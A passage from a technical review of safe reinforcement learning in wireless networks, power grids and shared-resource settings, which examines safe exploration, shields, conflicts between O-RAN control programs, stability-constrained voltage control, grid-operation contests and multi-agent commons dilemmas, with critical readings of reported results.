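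3. It tests the setting inside the region that has the most uncertainty per unit of cost.
4. It adds the result to the data and recalculates the region. The test reduces the uncertainty of neighbouring settings too, so some of them may now qualify.

SCOPE, the power controller described earlier, also worked outwards from a safe setting, but without such a margin.

Hammar and colleagues prove that the estimated safe region lies entirely inside the true one with at least a chosen probability α. The proof requires independent measurements, limited noise and a safety probability that varies smoothly with the settings. Measurements from a running network are rarely independent, because the load at any moment resembles the load a minute earlier. The estimates also converge to the true values only if the network's behaviour stays the same.

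The guarantee is modest at the values used in the main experiment, δ = 0.8 and α = 0.7. A setting that counts as safe may still break the requirements a fifth of the time, and there may be a 30% chance that the region includes settings that fail to meet that standard. Raising α widens the margin κ, so fewer settings qualify. Hammar and colleagues suggest that α = 1 would prevent all unsafe tests, but their formula then makes the margin infinite, leaving no settings to test.

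### What the region-mapping experiments measured

The first experiments simulated servers with a response-time limit of 50 milliseconds and two settings, processor and memory allocation. COL made about 6 unsafe trials before it converged. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard form of primal-dual learning, made about 63,000, and CPO, another constrained learning method, made about 60,000. When the safe region moved over time, COL made about 20 unsafe trials and found a smaller region.

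These figures show how many violations constrained training can permit, but they exaggerate COL's advantage. The two learning methods were trained to find a policy that used few resources, not to map the region. Low allocations were unsafe in this simulation, so rewarding low resource use encouraged violations.

Hammar and colleagues also ran a 5G network in software on two servers, with four base stations and simulated radio links. They first recorded 168 hours of operation. One task was to find processor allocations that kept throughput above 5 megabits per second and power below 95 watts. Allocations could range from 0.3 to 3 cores, but the records covered only 0.6 to 1.0. As a result, COL needed several unsafe trials, and the causal estimates made little difference.

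The other task was to decide how unequal the load on neighbouring cells must be before a phone moves to the quieter one. COL needed about a tenth as many unsafe trials on this task as a version without the causal estimates. But the 168 hours of records already covered every value of this setting, so much of the exploration took place before the unsafe trials were counted. Hammar and colleagues did not run the two reinforcement learning methods on this network because 60,000 trials of 15 seconds each would have taken 250 hours.

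### Checking transmissions before they happen

In *A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy*, Ibrahim and Nordin (2026) propose to prevent unsafe actions altogether. Their agent chooses which of 30 simulated devices may transmit at the same time. A *conflict graph* joins every pair of devices that would interfere too much with each other. If the agent's choice includes such a pair, a shield removes devices until no conflict remains.

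The controller also has an "empowerment budget", which starts at 8 and falls by 4 each time the shield corrects a risky choice. If the budget drops below 6, only one device may transmit until the budget recovers, so a single correction is enough to impose this restriction.

In 1,000 time slots, an agent without safeguards served about 4,000 packets, the shield alone served 2,300 to 2,700, and the shield with the budget served about 1,000. Ibrahim and Nordin call the shield alone "reactive", but it also corrected every unsafe choice before transmission, so in this test adding the budget cut throughput by more than half without making the system safer. The figure of 4,000 for the agent without safeguards is misleading because the simulator seems to have counted nearly all of that agent's packets as served, even when devices conflicted. About a third of all device pairs conflicted, so four devices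 chosen at random would avoid conflict only about 8% of the time (0.66⁶).

COL has to discover the safe limits, whereas this shield takes them as known. The shield's guarantee is absolute only if the conflict graph is correct, and the graph changes as devices move. Because the graph records only conflicts between pairs, it can also miss the combined interference of several devices. In Ibrahim and Nordin's model, a transmission succeeds if its signal, divided by the sum of all other signals and the noise, exceeds a threshold. With equal signals of 1, noise of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.8, two devices can transmit together, because 1/1.1 = 0.91. Three cannot, because 1/2.1 = 0.48, but the shield would let them, since no pair conflicts.

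### Control programs that work against each other

A network with one safe controller may become unsafe when the operator adds another. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, sets standards that let operators install control programs from different companies on the same network. Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, describe three kinds of conflict between such programs:

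- *Direct:* two programs change the same setting. One makes phones leave a crowded cell sooner, and another makes them stay longer to avoid dropped connections.
- *Indirect:* the programs change different settings that are known to affect the same measure of performance.
- *Implicit:* one program harms another's performance through a link that nobody has recorded. Operators discover it only after service gets worse.

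Conflicts between programs are harder to foresee when each is trained separately. A program trained without the others can learn a policy that is sensible by itself but works badly alongside them. Its developers may also keep its code secret.

*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) tested conflicts between control programs on a network emulator. One program tried to raise throughput and another to save energy, both by setting how much of the radio spectrum a network slice received. When they ran together, the slice's allocation swung back and forth. Throughput was about half of what the first program achieved alone, and the slice used more spectrum than under the second program alone. Both programs followed random scripts and did not learn. Three programs trained by reinforcement learning conflicted much less, but they shared a goal.

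PACIFISTA looks for conflicts between programs before installing them. It runs each program in a test environment, records the distribution of its settings and results, and scores the difference between two programs from 0 to 1. It then installs programs in order of priority and leaves out any whose conflict score with an installed program exceeds the operator's tolerance. The throughput and energy-saving programs scored 0.59, so with a tolerance of 0.3 they would not be installed together. However, the score depends on traffic and reception, and because it compares programs running alone, it does not show exactly what they will do together.

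Other systems detect conflicts during operation. The one in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) compares network performance with its targets. When performance falls short, the system looks up which settings affect it and which programs control them, then passes the case to a component that settles the conflict. The rule-based version can't detect an implicit conflict if its tables lack the relevant link. Learned detectors are meant to infer such links, but changes in traffic can have the same effects as a conflict.

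The simplest way to settle a conflict is to give one program priority and block the other's command before it reaches the base station. Researchers have also proposed choosing a compromise based on how much each program reports it would gain. Programs can exploit this by misreporting, and Wadud and colleagues cite a simulation in which false reports reduced overall performance by 10%. Training the programs as a team could prevent some conflicts, but it would require competing companies to cooperate. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) notes a similar trade-off between settling conflicts well and leaving companies' programs independent.

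Intervening can also do harm if the system has misjudged the conflict. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) therefore adds a step between detecting a conflict and settling it. The system intervenes only if it is confident enough in its prediction of the effect on performance. The paper tests this on a simulated conflict between a program that extends coverage and one that saves energy.

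### From simulation to live networks

In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between two programs, using real radio transmissions and five phones. One program divided the spectrum among three slices, and the other guaranteed 40% of it to one phone in each slice. In 17 minutes, the detector logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts. The direct and indirect conflicts were inevitable, because the first program could never give a slice more than 39%, and three guarantees of 40% add up to 120%. Changing traffic may have caused the implicit ones. Both programs followed fixed rules, and the team did not measure harm to users.

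The test also revealed a problem for any safeguard that caps a slice's share. During a busy period, slices exceeded their caps 39% of the time because the base station treated the caps as weights rather than firm limits. A simulation that assumed firm limits would have missed this.

OnSlicing's tests also used real radios, but the agents made a decision every five seconds instead of every 15 minutes, the interval Liu and colleagues consider typical of working networks. The agents usually needed up to 100 rounds of 1,000 decisions, which would take almost three years at normal speed. Liu and colleagues expect learning to take weeks or months in practice and suggest sharing what agents learn across the network to shorten it.

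Wadud and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on O-RAN conflicts and related control problems. Of these, 41 used simulation and 19 used a working controller or testbed. None showed the whole process of detecting an implicit conflict, correcting it and confirming the network's recovery on a testbed. The largest study of an operator's data covered 800 cells of a 4G network, but it only checked proposed changes against past records and did not control the live network.

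## Power networks where stability is built into the policy

Rooftop solar panels can push the voltage on local power lines too high at noon, and heavy demand can pull it too low in the evening. Either can damage the appliances of people who didn't cause it. The inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the network can correct the voltage, and a reinforcement learning agent can learn how strongly each should respond. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* that a simple condition on the policy is enough to bring the voltage back into range. They then built a neural network that meets the condition whatever it learns.

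### How a correction can make the voltage worse

A local network carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses along branching lines. Inverters can supply or absorb *reactive power*, which moves back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. Supplying it raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

Suppose an inverter measures its voltage error e, the difference from the nominal voltage, and changes its reactive power at a rate of −k × e until the next measurement. If ΔT is the time between measurements and one unit of reactive power changes the voltage by X, then

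eₜ₊₁ = (1 − c)eₜ, where c = kXΔT.

An error of 8% then develops in one of three ways:

| c | Error after each correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% | Smooth recovery |
| 1.5 | 8%, −4%, 2%, −1% | Swings that die out |
| 2.5 | 8%, −12%, 18%, −27% | Swings that grow |

Devices that are stable on their own can be unstable together. For example, suppose two inverters have c = 1.5, and each changes its neighbour's voltage by 90% as much as its own. If both voltages are 8% too high and both inverters respond, the error in each voltage becomes 8 − 1.5 × 1.9 × 8 = −14.8%. The next correction takes it to about 27%.

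Droop control, a simple linear rule in the IEEE 1547 standard for connecting such devices, involves no learning but can also become unstable if engineers choose k badly. But a linear rule has only one k to check, whereas a neural network can respond with a different strength at every voltage.

An agent's average performance may not reveal that it is unsafe. Shi and colleagues trained an agent with DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, and tested it on 500 voltage disturbances. It restored the voltage in 43 steps on average, compared with 48 for a linear rule. Yet in 30% to 40% of the tests, the final voltage was more than 5% from nominal. The average obscures these failures because each test stopped after 100 steps, so a voltage that would never have recovered counted as taking 100 steps.

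### A quantity that keeps falling

Shi and colleagues use a simplified model that ignores the power lost in the lines:

v = Xq + d.

Here v lists the voltages, q lists the reactive power from each device, and d lists what the voltages would be without any correction. X is now a table of the devices' effects on each other. How strongly two devices affect each other depends on the reactance (opposition to changes in current) of the lines they share on the way to the substation, so two houses at the end of the same long line affect each other strongly.

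Each device i has its own policy gᵢ, which turns the local voltage vᵢ into a rate of change of reactive power. The devices do not communicate. To prove that the voltages settle, Shi and colleagues use a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is never negative and keeps falling until the system reaches an acceptable state. Theirs is

V = ½ g(v)ᵀ X g(v),

which for a single device is just ½Xg². V is large when the devices are making strong corrections and zero when they have stopped. If v̇ᵢ is the speed at which voltage i is changing, then V changes at the rate

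dV/dt = Σ gᵢ′(vᵢ) × v̇ᵢ².

A square is never negative, so V cannot rise if every slope gᵢ′ is zero or negative. The theorem therefore sets three conditions for each device. The device must do nothing while its voltage is within the permitted range. Outside that range, its response must always fall as the voltage rises, meaning that it absorbs more or supplies less. The size of the response must also grow without limit as the voltage error grows. If every device meets these conditions, the voltages at all the controlled points return to the permitted range, wherever they start.

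### A neural network that cannot break the rule

Let x be the amount by which the voltage exceeds its upper limit. The network calculates

ξ(x) = w₁ max(0, x) + w₂ max(0, x − b₂) + w₃ max(0, x − b₃) + …,

and the device responds with −ξ(x). The thresholds b₂, b₃, … increase, so the terms switch on one after another. The slope of ξ on each stretch is the sum of the weights switched on so far, and the design keeps all these sums positive. For example, weights of 3, −2 and 4 give slopes of 3, 1 and 5. The response can be steep at one voltage and gentle at another, but never turns back. A mirror image of this network handles voltages that are too low.

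Training can change the weights only in ways that keep the sums positive, so even an untrained policy meets the condition. A poor reward can make the policy slow or wasteful, but it cannot make it unstable within the model. The proof covers the whole recovery and every policy of this form, whereas Canopy's certificates for Internet senders cover one decision at a time.

### What the constraint costs and gains

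The first tests simulated a network in Southern California with 56 connection points and five controlled solar generators. The constrained agent always restored the voltage, in 32 steps on average, a third fewer than the linear rule. In a follow-up, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, used learning to tune the linear rule as well, which made it a stronger rival. They ran 500 disturbances on each of four simulated networks:

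| Network | Linear rule, steps | Constrained agent, steps | Tests in which the unconstrained agent failed | Unconstrained agent's steps when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 points, one phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | About 4% | 2.3 |
| 123 points, one phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | About 63% | 29.1 |
| 13 points, three phases | 19.8 | 14.6 | About 66% | 5.4 |
| 123 points, three phases | 18.2 | 12.7 | 57% | 6.1 |

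The constrained agent never failed. The last column suggests that the constraint can make the agent much slower, although the unconstrained agent may have succeeded mainly in the easier tests.

On the smallest network, Feng and colleagues also tested a central planner given the exact X. It took 4.6 steps, about the same as the constrained agent, but each decision took 450 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 for the agent. The agent had an advantage because its training simulator included line losses, which the planner's model ignored.

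### When the network model is wrong

Operators often don't know the exact properties of their lines, and they can change a network's layout. The theorem still applies because it only requires X to be *positive definite*, whatever its exact values. This guarantees that V is positive whenever a device is acting. In a single-phase branching network, X is positive definite if every line has positive reactance. Three-phase networks need a further assumption about how the phases affect each other.

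This independence from X assumes that devices correct the voltage continuously. Real devices act at intervals, and Feng and colleagues show that the response then also must not be too steep. For one device, the slope has to satisfy

−2/(XΔT) < slope < 0,

which is the condition 0 < c < 2 from the example. An inverter with c = 1.5 becomes unstable if the true X is 40% higher than expected, because c is then 2.1. Feng and colleagues expect the limit to matter little in practice, since inverters typically take thousands of measurements a second. Their simulations left less room. On the 13-point network the condition required more than 0.82 corrections per second, and the tests made one per second.

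The proof also leaves out several things that happen on real networks:

- *Limited equipment.* An inverter can supply only so much reactive power, and once every device has reached its maximum, no policy can move the voltage further.
- *Late measurements.* If readings arrived one period late, the single inverter in the example would be stable only for c below 1.
- *Changing conditions.* The theorem holds d fixed, but passing clouds and changing demand keep moving it. It also sets no deadline for recovery.
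- *Points without a device.* Their voltages may stay out of range.

The proof also omits line losses, but the simulations included them and the constrained agent still restored the voltage every time. This is good evidence that the simplified model is close enough for these networks, though it does not extend the proof to other networks.

Other researchers have looked for looser conditions that still guarantee stability. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, calculate a separate slope limit for each device from X. This cut the average cost by about 5% compared with using the same limit for every device, but the guarantee then depends on knowing X. Devices that can communicate can meet a looser condition collectively, according to *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*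 (2025).

### How a high-voltage grid fails

There is no comparably simple condition for the high-voltage grids that carry electricity across a country. Their operators must keep every line below its limit, which they can do by *redispatch* (paying power stations to change their output) or by changing the grid's layout. Flipping switches in a substation to reroute power costs almost nothing, but there are many possible combinations. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 55 possible switching actions, and some substations have more than 65,000.

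From 2019 to 2023, researchers competed to build agents for this task in a series called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes the series' aim as speeding up progress, as shared image collections did for computer vision. The contests used Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE. The first grid had 20 lines, and by 2020 contestants had to manage 59, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). Some versions include an opponent that disconnects lines without warning, as storms do.

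A simulated grid fails if it cannot meet the total demand or if part of it becomes cut off. Line failures can spread quickly. Suppose three equal lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry 80 megawatts each. If a storm takes out one, the other two have to carry 120 megawatts each. The simulator disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two five-minute steps, so without a correction it would disconnect both.

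*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned Grid2Op into a standard set of tests, with help from staff of grid operators in France, Britain and Germany. An agent's score is the share of a simulated month for which it keeps the grid running.

### Why agents wait until a line is nearly full

Doing nothing is usually the best action on a power grid. An agent that decides every five minutes has thousands of chances to make a harmless situation worse. One of the first contest winners therefore let its agent act only when a line came close to its limit, and all later contest agents have used such a threshold.

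In RL2Grid the threshold is 95% of a line's capacity. A second rule can also return the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time, once all lines are below the threshold. Marchesini and colleagues modelled this on human operators, who prefer the original layout in normal conditions. For PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, the average scores were:

| Grid | Agent acts at every step | Agent acts only above 95% | Second rule also restores the layout |
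|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, with surprise outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, with surprise outages | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

These agents chose from only 50 switching actions, the easiest level for each grid. Even so, the larger grids collapsed after little more than a week on average. Training runs had a limit of 48 hours, so longer training might have helped.

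With the threshold, a simple rule handles normal conditions and the agent takes over when problems arise, which is the reverse of Mao's load balancer. This makes learning easier but offers less protection, because there is no fallback if the agent chooses badly.

On the smallest grid, Marchesini and colleagues also tried constrained training with a multiplier. One version penalised unmet demand and cut-off areas, with a budget of zero, and the other penalised overloaded lines. The agents performed badly and still broke their limits often, and their overloads were more severe than those of agents without constraints. The team suspects the constraints made the task too hard to learn. A budget of zero may add to the difficulty, because the multiplier can then rise but never fall under the basic update rule, which OnSlicing used.

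### Simulating an action before taking it

In many contest agents, the policy proposes several promising actions, and the controller simulates each one and carries out the one with the best result. If a line is at 103% of its capacity and three proposals would bring the highest line load on the grid to 97%, 91% and 108%, the controller picks the second, even if the policy ranked it last. BCOOLER filters cooling actions in a similar way, but with learned predictions instead of a physical simulation.

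An agent that looks only one step ahead can still choose an action that relieves one line but leaves no remedy for the next overload. The winner of the 2022 contest therefore searched through sequences of actions, using a method based on AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) studied which versions of this method work best on the grid with 14 substations. Their baseline agent simulates up to 250 possibilities whenever a line passes 98% of its limit.

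The best version kept the grid running for 98.4% of the available time, compared with 91.8% for a strong PPO agent with hand-written rules and 10.5% for doing nothing. The search agent needed about 40 million training steps, while the PPO agent needed about 100,000.

Simpler rewards and observations helped the agents. The best reward depended only on whether the grid survived, while one that combined several goals reached only about 56%. Agents given only the load on each line learned faster than those given complete measurements. Removing duplicate actions also helped, but cutting the list further worked less well, probably because it removed some of the actions that could relieve a severe overload.

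A score of 98.4% corresponds to a blackout in about one month out of thirty, if failed months break down halfway through on average. The score also averages the best result from each of four training runs, so it overstates the method's typical performance. And because the agent is tested in the same simulator it uses for planning, the score does not show how it would perform if a real grid behaved differently.

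Real grids are also much larger, with hundreds or thousands of connection points. Their operators must ensure that the grid can survive the loss of any single component, but a simulated opponent that disconnects random lines tests only some of these losses. Programs based on expert rules and exhaustive search took several top-three places in the contests, so learning is not always the best method even in the simulator.

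### Known limits and a fallback policy

Some energy systems are simple enough for engineers to write down the limits and a safe rule in advance. Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues simulated one such system in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (2022). The simulated site has a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, solar panels, a wind turbine and storage for heat and electricity. Every 15 minutes, an agent sets the output of the equipment to keep energy costs low. The main limit is that heat production must stay within 15% of demand.

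They compared three ways to enforce this limit:

- *SafeFallback* checks each proposed action and replaces it with a fallback policy if it fails. The fallback runs the heat and power unit first and the boiler for the rest. If demand is 1.4 megawatts, for example, the unit supplies its maximum of 1 and the boiler supplies 0.4.
- *GiveSafe* rejects an unsafe action, gives the agent a penalty and asks for another until one passes.
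- *OptLayer*, an earlier method, corrects the action as a safety layer does.

The scores below are relative to an agent that trained without a safeguard, and training lasted 15 simulated years:

| Method | Score before training | Score after training | Heat mismatch before | Heat mismatch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 35.5% | 100% | 146% | 21% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
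| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

The fallback policy helped most at the start. The agent without a safeguard took almost two and a half simulated years to match the score SafeFallback had before any training. But SafeFallback's heat mismatch grew as the agent learned, because the agent saved money by using some of the 15% mismatch that the limit allowed. A good optimiser will do this even if users would prefer a tighter limit.

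Ceusters and colleagues describe the protection as a hard guarantee, but it depends on how accurately the models predict heat output. Before training, OptLayer slightly exceeded the 15% limit, but it used cruder models than the other two methods, so the comparison is not entirely fair to it. When the team gave SafeFallback simpler models of the heat pump and heat store, its initial mismatch rose from 7.0% to 7.6%. The simulation also assumed an unlimited connection to the electricity grid, so it did not test whether the safeguards could protect other users' supply.

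### Who operates the grid in 2026

Marchesini and colleagues reported in 2025 that human operators changed grid layouts by hand, guided by what had worked before. They described RL2Grid as a first step and said more realistic simulators were needed before anyone could deploy an agent.

The projects announced since then mostly concern planning and advice. In July, Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. In *generative artificial intelligence for the power grid*, NLR, one of the laboratories involved, lists control and operations support among the possible uses of the grid models it is developing. The Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new connections, according to Walton (2026)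 in *Machine Learning Curves*.

The New York utility Con Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and early detection of equipment faults. None of these accounts describes a reinforcement learning agent that operates switches or sets voltages on a live grid. New York's regulators found that the extent of AI in the state's utility operations "remains unclear", so such an agent could still be in use.

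## Many learners drawing on one common stock

Most of the safeguards described so far protect a system from one controller, or from a few that an operator can coordinate. They help much less when many independent learners draw on a stock that has to renew itself. Each learner can earn a high reward and pass every check on its own actions while the group uses up the stock. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons, and fisheries and grazing land are the classic examples.

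### Five users and one lake

A lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Five users fish in it every month, and whatever they leave then doubles, up to that limit. If each user takes 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. The users can continue indefinitely, and each gets 120 tonnes a year.

Suppose one user starts taking 20 tonnes a month and the others still take 10:

| Month | Fish at the start | Catch | Fish left | Fish after doubling |
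|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

In the third month the users want 60 tonnes but find only 40. If they divide the 40 tonnes in proportion to what each wanted, the greedy user ends up with about 53 tonnes in total and the others with about 27 each. If all five take 20 tonnes in the first month, they empty the lake and end up with only 20 tonnes each.

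Even the greedy user loses most of its 120 tonnes by overfishing, so a far-sighted user would hold back if it could count on the others to keep taking 10 tonnes each. But if the others catch whatever they can, a user does better to take a tonne now than to leave it, because a tonne left in the water becomes two next month and the user gets only a fifth of them, or 0.4 tonnes. A user alone on the lake would get both tonnes, so it would gain by waiting unless it valued next month's fish at less than half as much as this month's.

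A shield on each user would not prevent the collapse. A shield that models only one user and the lake would correctly allow that user to take 20 tonnes, because the remaining 80 grow back to 100. But if five users each take 20 tonnes, every shield allows it and the lake is emptied. A fallback policy that takes over when the stock runs low would also fail, because the stock can go from full to empty in a single step.

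### Learners that strip an orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) let independent Q-learning agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple earned a reward of 1. At each step, an empty spot regrew an apple with a probability of 10% if more than four apples were nearby, 1% if only one or two were, and zero if none were. A patch that the agents stripped therefore stayed bare until the 1,000-step episode ended. Agents could also "tag" each other with a beam that removed the target from the game for 25 steps. Tagging itself earned no reward.

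No single number describes how such a group is doing, so the team used four:

- *Efficiency* is the total reward per step.
- *Sustainability* is the average time at which agents collect their apples. It is low if they take everything early.
- *Peace* is the average number of agents that are not serving a time-out.
- *Equality* is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ), where Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i and N is the number of agents. It is 1 when all get the same.

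The lake example shows why equality alone is not enough. Equality is about 0.87 when one user takes 20, but it is a perfect 1 when all five users take 20 and the fish are gone at once.

Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered around and apples stayed plentiful. They learned to head for dense patches and stopped tagging, since it brought them nothing. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they had acted at random.

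After about 1,500 episodes, the agents learned that tagging a rival left more apples for themselves. As fighting spread, peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were harvesting at any moment. Similarly, five users who each take 20 tonnes empty the lake, but if three are always locked out, the other two leave 60 tonnes, which grow back to 100. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, the agents learned much less sustainable policies.

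Testing one agent alone would not have revealed the problem. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably. In the group, each agent kept getting better at finding apples while its reward fell.

### Divided territories

Perolat and colleagues then gave only one of twelve agents the ability to tag. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested its apples without exhausting them. It earned more than the others, which exhausted the apples on the rest of the map.

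When all twelve agents could tag, the outcome depended on the walls. On maps where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the reward for a long time. If one region was also more fertile than the rest, the other agents never caught up. On maps with several entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn this gained no lasting advantage.

Territories discourage overuse because the owner suffers all the consequences, but they don't determine who becomes an owner. In these experiments, it was whoever learned to fight first, which is hard to defend as a way of dividing a public resource. The agents also fought more than was best for the group. Late in training, an agent always earned more by tagging than by not tagging, but the group's average reward was highest when seven of its members did not tag.

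Other remedies work at different points. The table applies each to a user who takes 20 tonnes from the lake while the others take 10:

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on the greedy user |
|---|---|---|
| Territories | Who bears the loss | It empties its own fifth of the lake |
| Rewards that count inequality | The learner's reward | Its score falls because it has more than the others |
| Binding agreement | Payments between users | It compensates the other four |
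| Tax | The cost of taking | It pays for each extra tonne |
| Quota | The permitted actions | It cannot take the extra 10 tonnes |

### Rewards that count inequality

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) changed the reward itself. They started from a model that economists use to explain why people give up money for fairness. If agent i earns rᵢ in a group of N, its score becomes

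rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums cover the other agents j. The α term penalises having less than others, which the team likens to envy. The β term penalises having more, which it likens to guilt. Since agents in a game earn rewards at different moments, the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

On the lake, a user with β = 0.05 that takes 20 tonnes loses only 0.5 points in a single comparison, so it still gains by taking more. The total penalty is larger because the running totals repeat the comparison at later steps. Envy works indirectly. With α = 5, a user that has 10 tonnes while one other has 20 loses 12.5 points and scores −2.5, which gives it a strong reason to punish the other user if it can.

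Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games. *Harvest* resembles Perolat's orchard, except that agents can fine each other. A fine takes 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target. A single envious agent was enough to make the whole group harvest sustainably. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Envy did not help in this game, because fining an agent for not cleaning does not make cleaning more rewarding. But in groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river and the total reward rose.

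Delaying the inequality penalty removed the benefit, which supports the team's explanation that the penalty acts as an early warning. An agent has difficulty connecting its current harvest with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, but the inequality appears immediately.

Both versions have drawbacks. Fines used up much of what the group gained in Harvest. Guilt worked only if most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. The method also requires that every agent can see what the others earn and that somebody can set their rewards. A company that trains its own fleet of agents can set their rewards, but a cloud platform cannot set those of its customers.

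### Binding agreements

Selfish agents can also agree to change each other's incentives. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a stage before the game, where one agent proposes a contract. The contract specifies reward payments between agents based on their actions, and takes effect only if all agents accept. Agents remain free to choose any action.

Their first example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. Defecting is always better for the individual, so both end up with −2. Suppose they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. A lone defector now gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector now yields −3 + 1.5 = −1.5, which is better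 than the −2 from defecting. Both players therefore cooperate and prefer signing to not signing.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this works in any game whose state all the agents can see, provided the agents can write detailed enough contracts with large enough payments. With such contracts, the total reward is as high as possible whenever no agent can gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game. They also trained groups of two, four and eight agents. In Harvest and Cleanup, their training method came close to, and sometimes exceeded, the results of a single controller that chose every agent's actions.

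The proof shows that the gain can be split unfairly, because the agent that proposes the contract can keep all of it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer can demand a signing fee of 1, which leaves it with 0 and the other player with −2, what that player would have had without a contract. The theorem also assumes perfect enforcement, since the contract changes the rewards directly and nobody can refuse to pay.

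A contract protects a common stock only if everyone who draws on it can take part, because an agreement among some users can be directed against the rest. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) used contracts that fix the signatories' actions instead of their payments. When two agents that could sign contracts played against a third that could not, the two learned to ally and eliminate the third.

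### Taxes and quotas set by a planner

If the lake's users share next month's fish equally, a user who catches an extra tonne gains 1 tonne now and loses 0.4 tonnes later. A tax worth more than 0.6 tonnes on each extra tonne therefore removes the incentive to catch it. A quota of 10 tonnes per user has the same effect without a payment.

A small error in a fixed quota can wipe out the stock. If the planner sets the quota at 11 tonnes per user instead of the correct 10, the users catch 55 tonnes a month. The stock falls from 100 tonnes to 90, then 70, then 30, and is gone in the fourth month. With a quota set as a share of the stock, a similar error depletes it much more slowly. If each user may take 11% of the fish instead of the correct 10%, the stock shrinks by a tenth each month, and about 31 tonnes remain at the start of the twelfth. The planner has more time to notice the error but must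 keep measuring the stock.

A planner can also learn what to charge or pay. Pelcner, Alves and colleagues simulated landowners who share a pool of pollinators and are paid by an algorithm to act sustainably. The algorithm spent its money more efficiently when it used learned approximations of each owner's behavior than when it simulated the owners' true models.

*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner with fixed budgets, such as limits on energy or staff. In each round, users report how much they value a resource. The planner charges an internal price for using up a budget and gives the resource to the user whose report exceeds that price by the most. The price rises when consumption is faster than the budget allows, as in the mobile network that set prices for its slices.

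Users who understand this rule can manipulate it. Suppose user A draws on one budget and all the others draw on a second. If A reports a low value today, the resource goes to someone else. The second budget then shrinks faster and its price rises, so the planner favours A tomorrow.

Dai and colleagues let simulated users learn their reporting strategies by Q-learning. In the basic test, with five users, two standard methods achieved 67% to 68% of the best possible total value. Reports were almost unrelated to what users really valued, with a correlation of at most 0.06. The team's own method reached 85%, and the correlation rose to 0.75. It uses three safeguards:

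- The winner pays an amount that depends on the competing reports and the budget price, which removes the immediate gain from exaggerating.
- The planner keeps its prices fixed for a period, so a false report cannot change them at once.
- In occasional random rounds, the planner offers the resource to one user at a random price. A user who misreports its value risks a bad deal.

Of the three safeguards, payments seem to contribute the most. The standard methods charge users nothing, so users lose nothing by exaggerating. When Dai and colleagues kept only the payments in another test, the total value reached 92.6% of the best possible, compared with 89.3% with all three safeguards. The other two, slower prices and random rounds, made the reports somewhat more truthful but lowered the total value.

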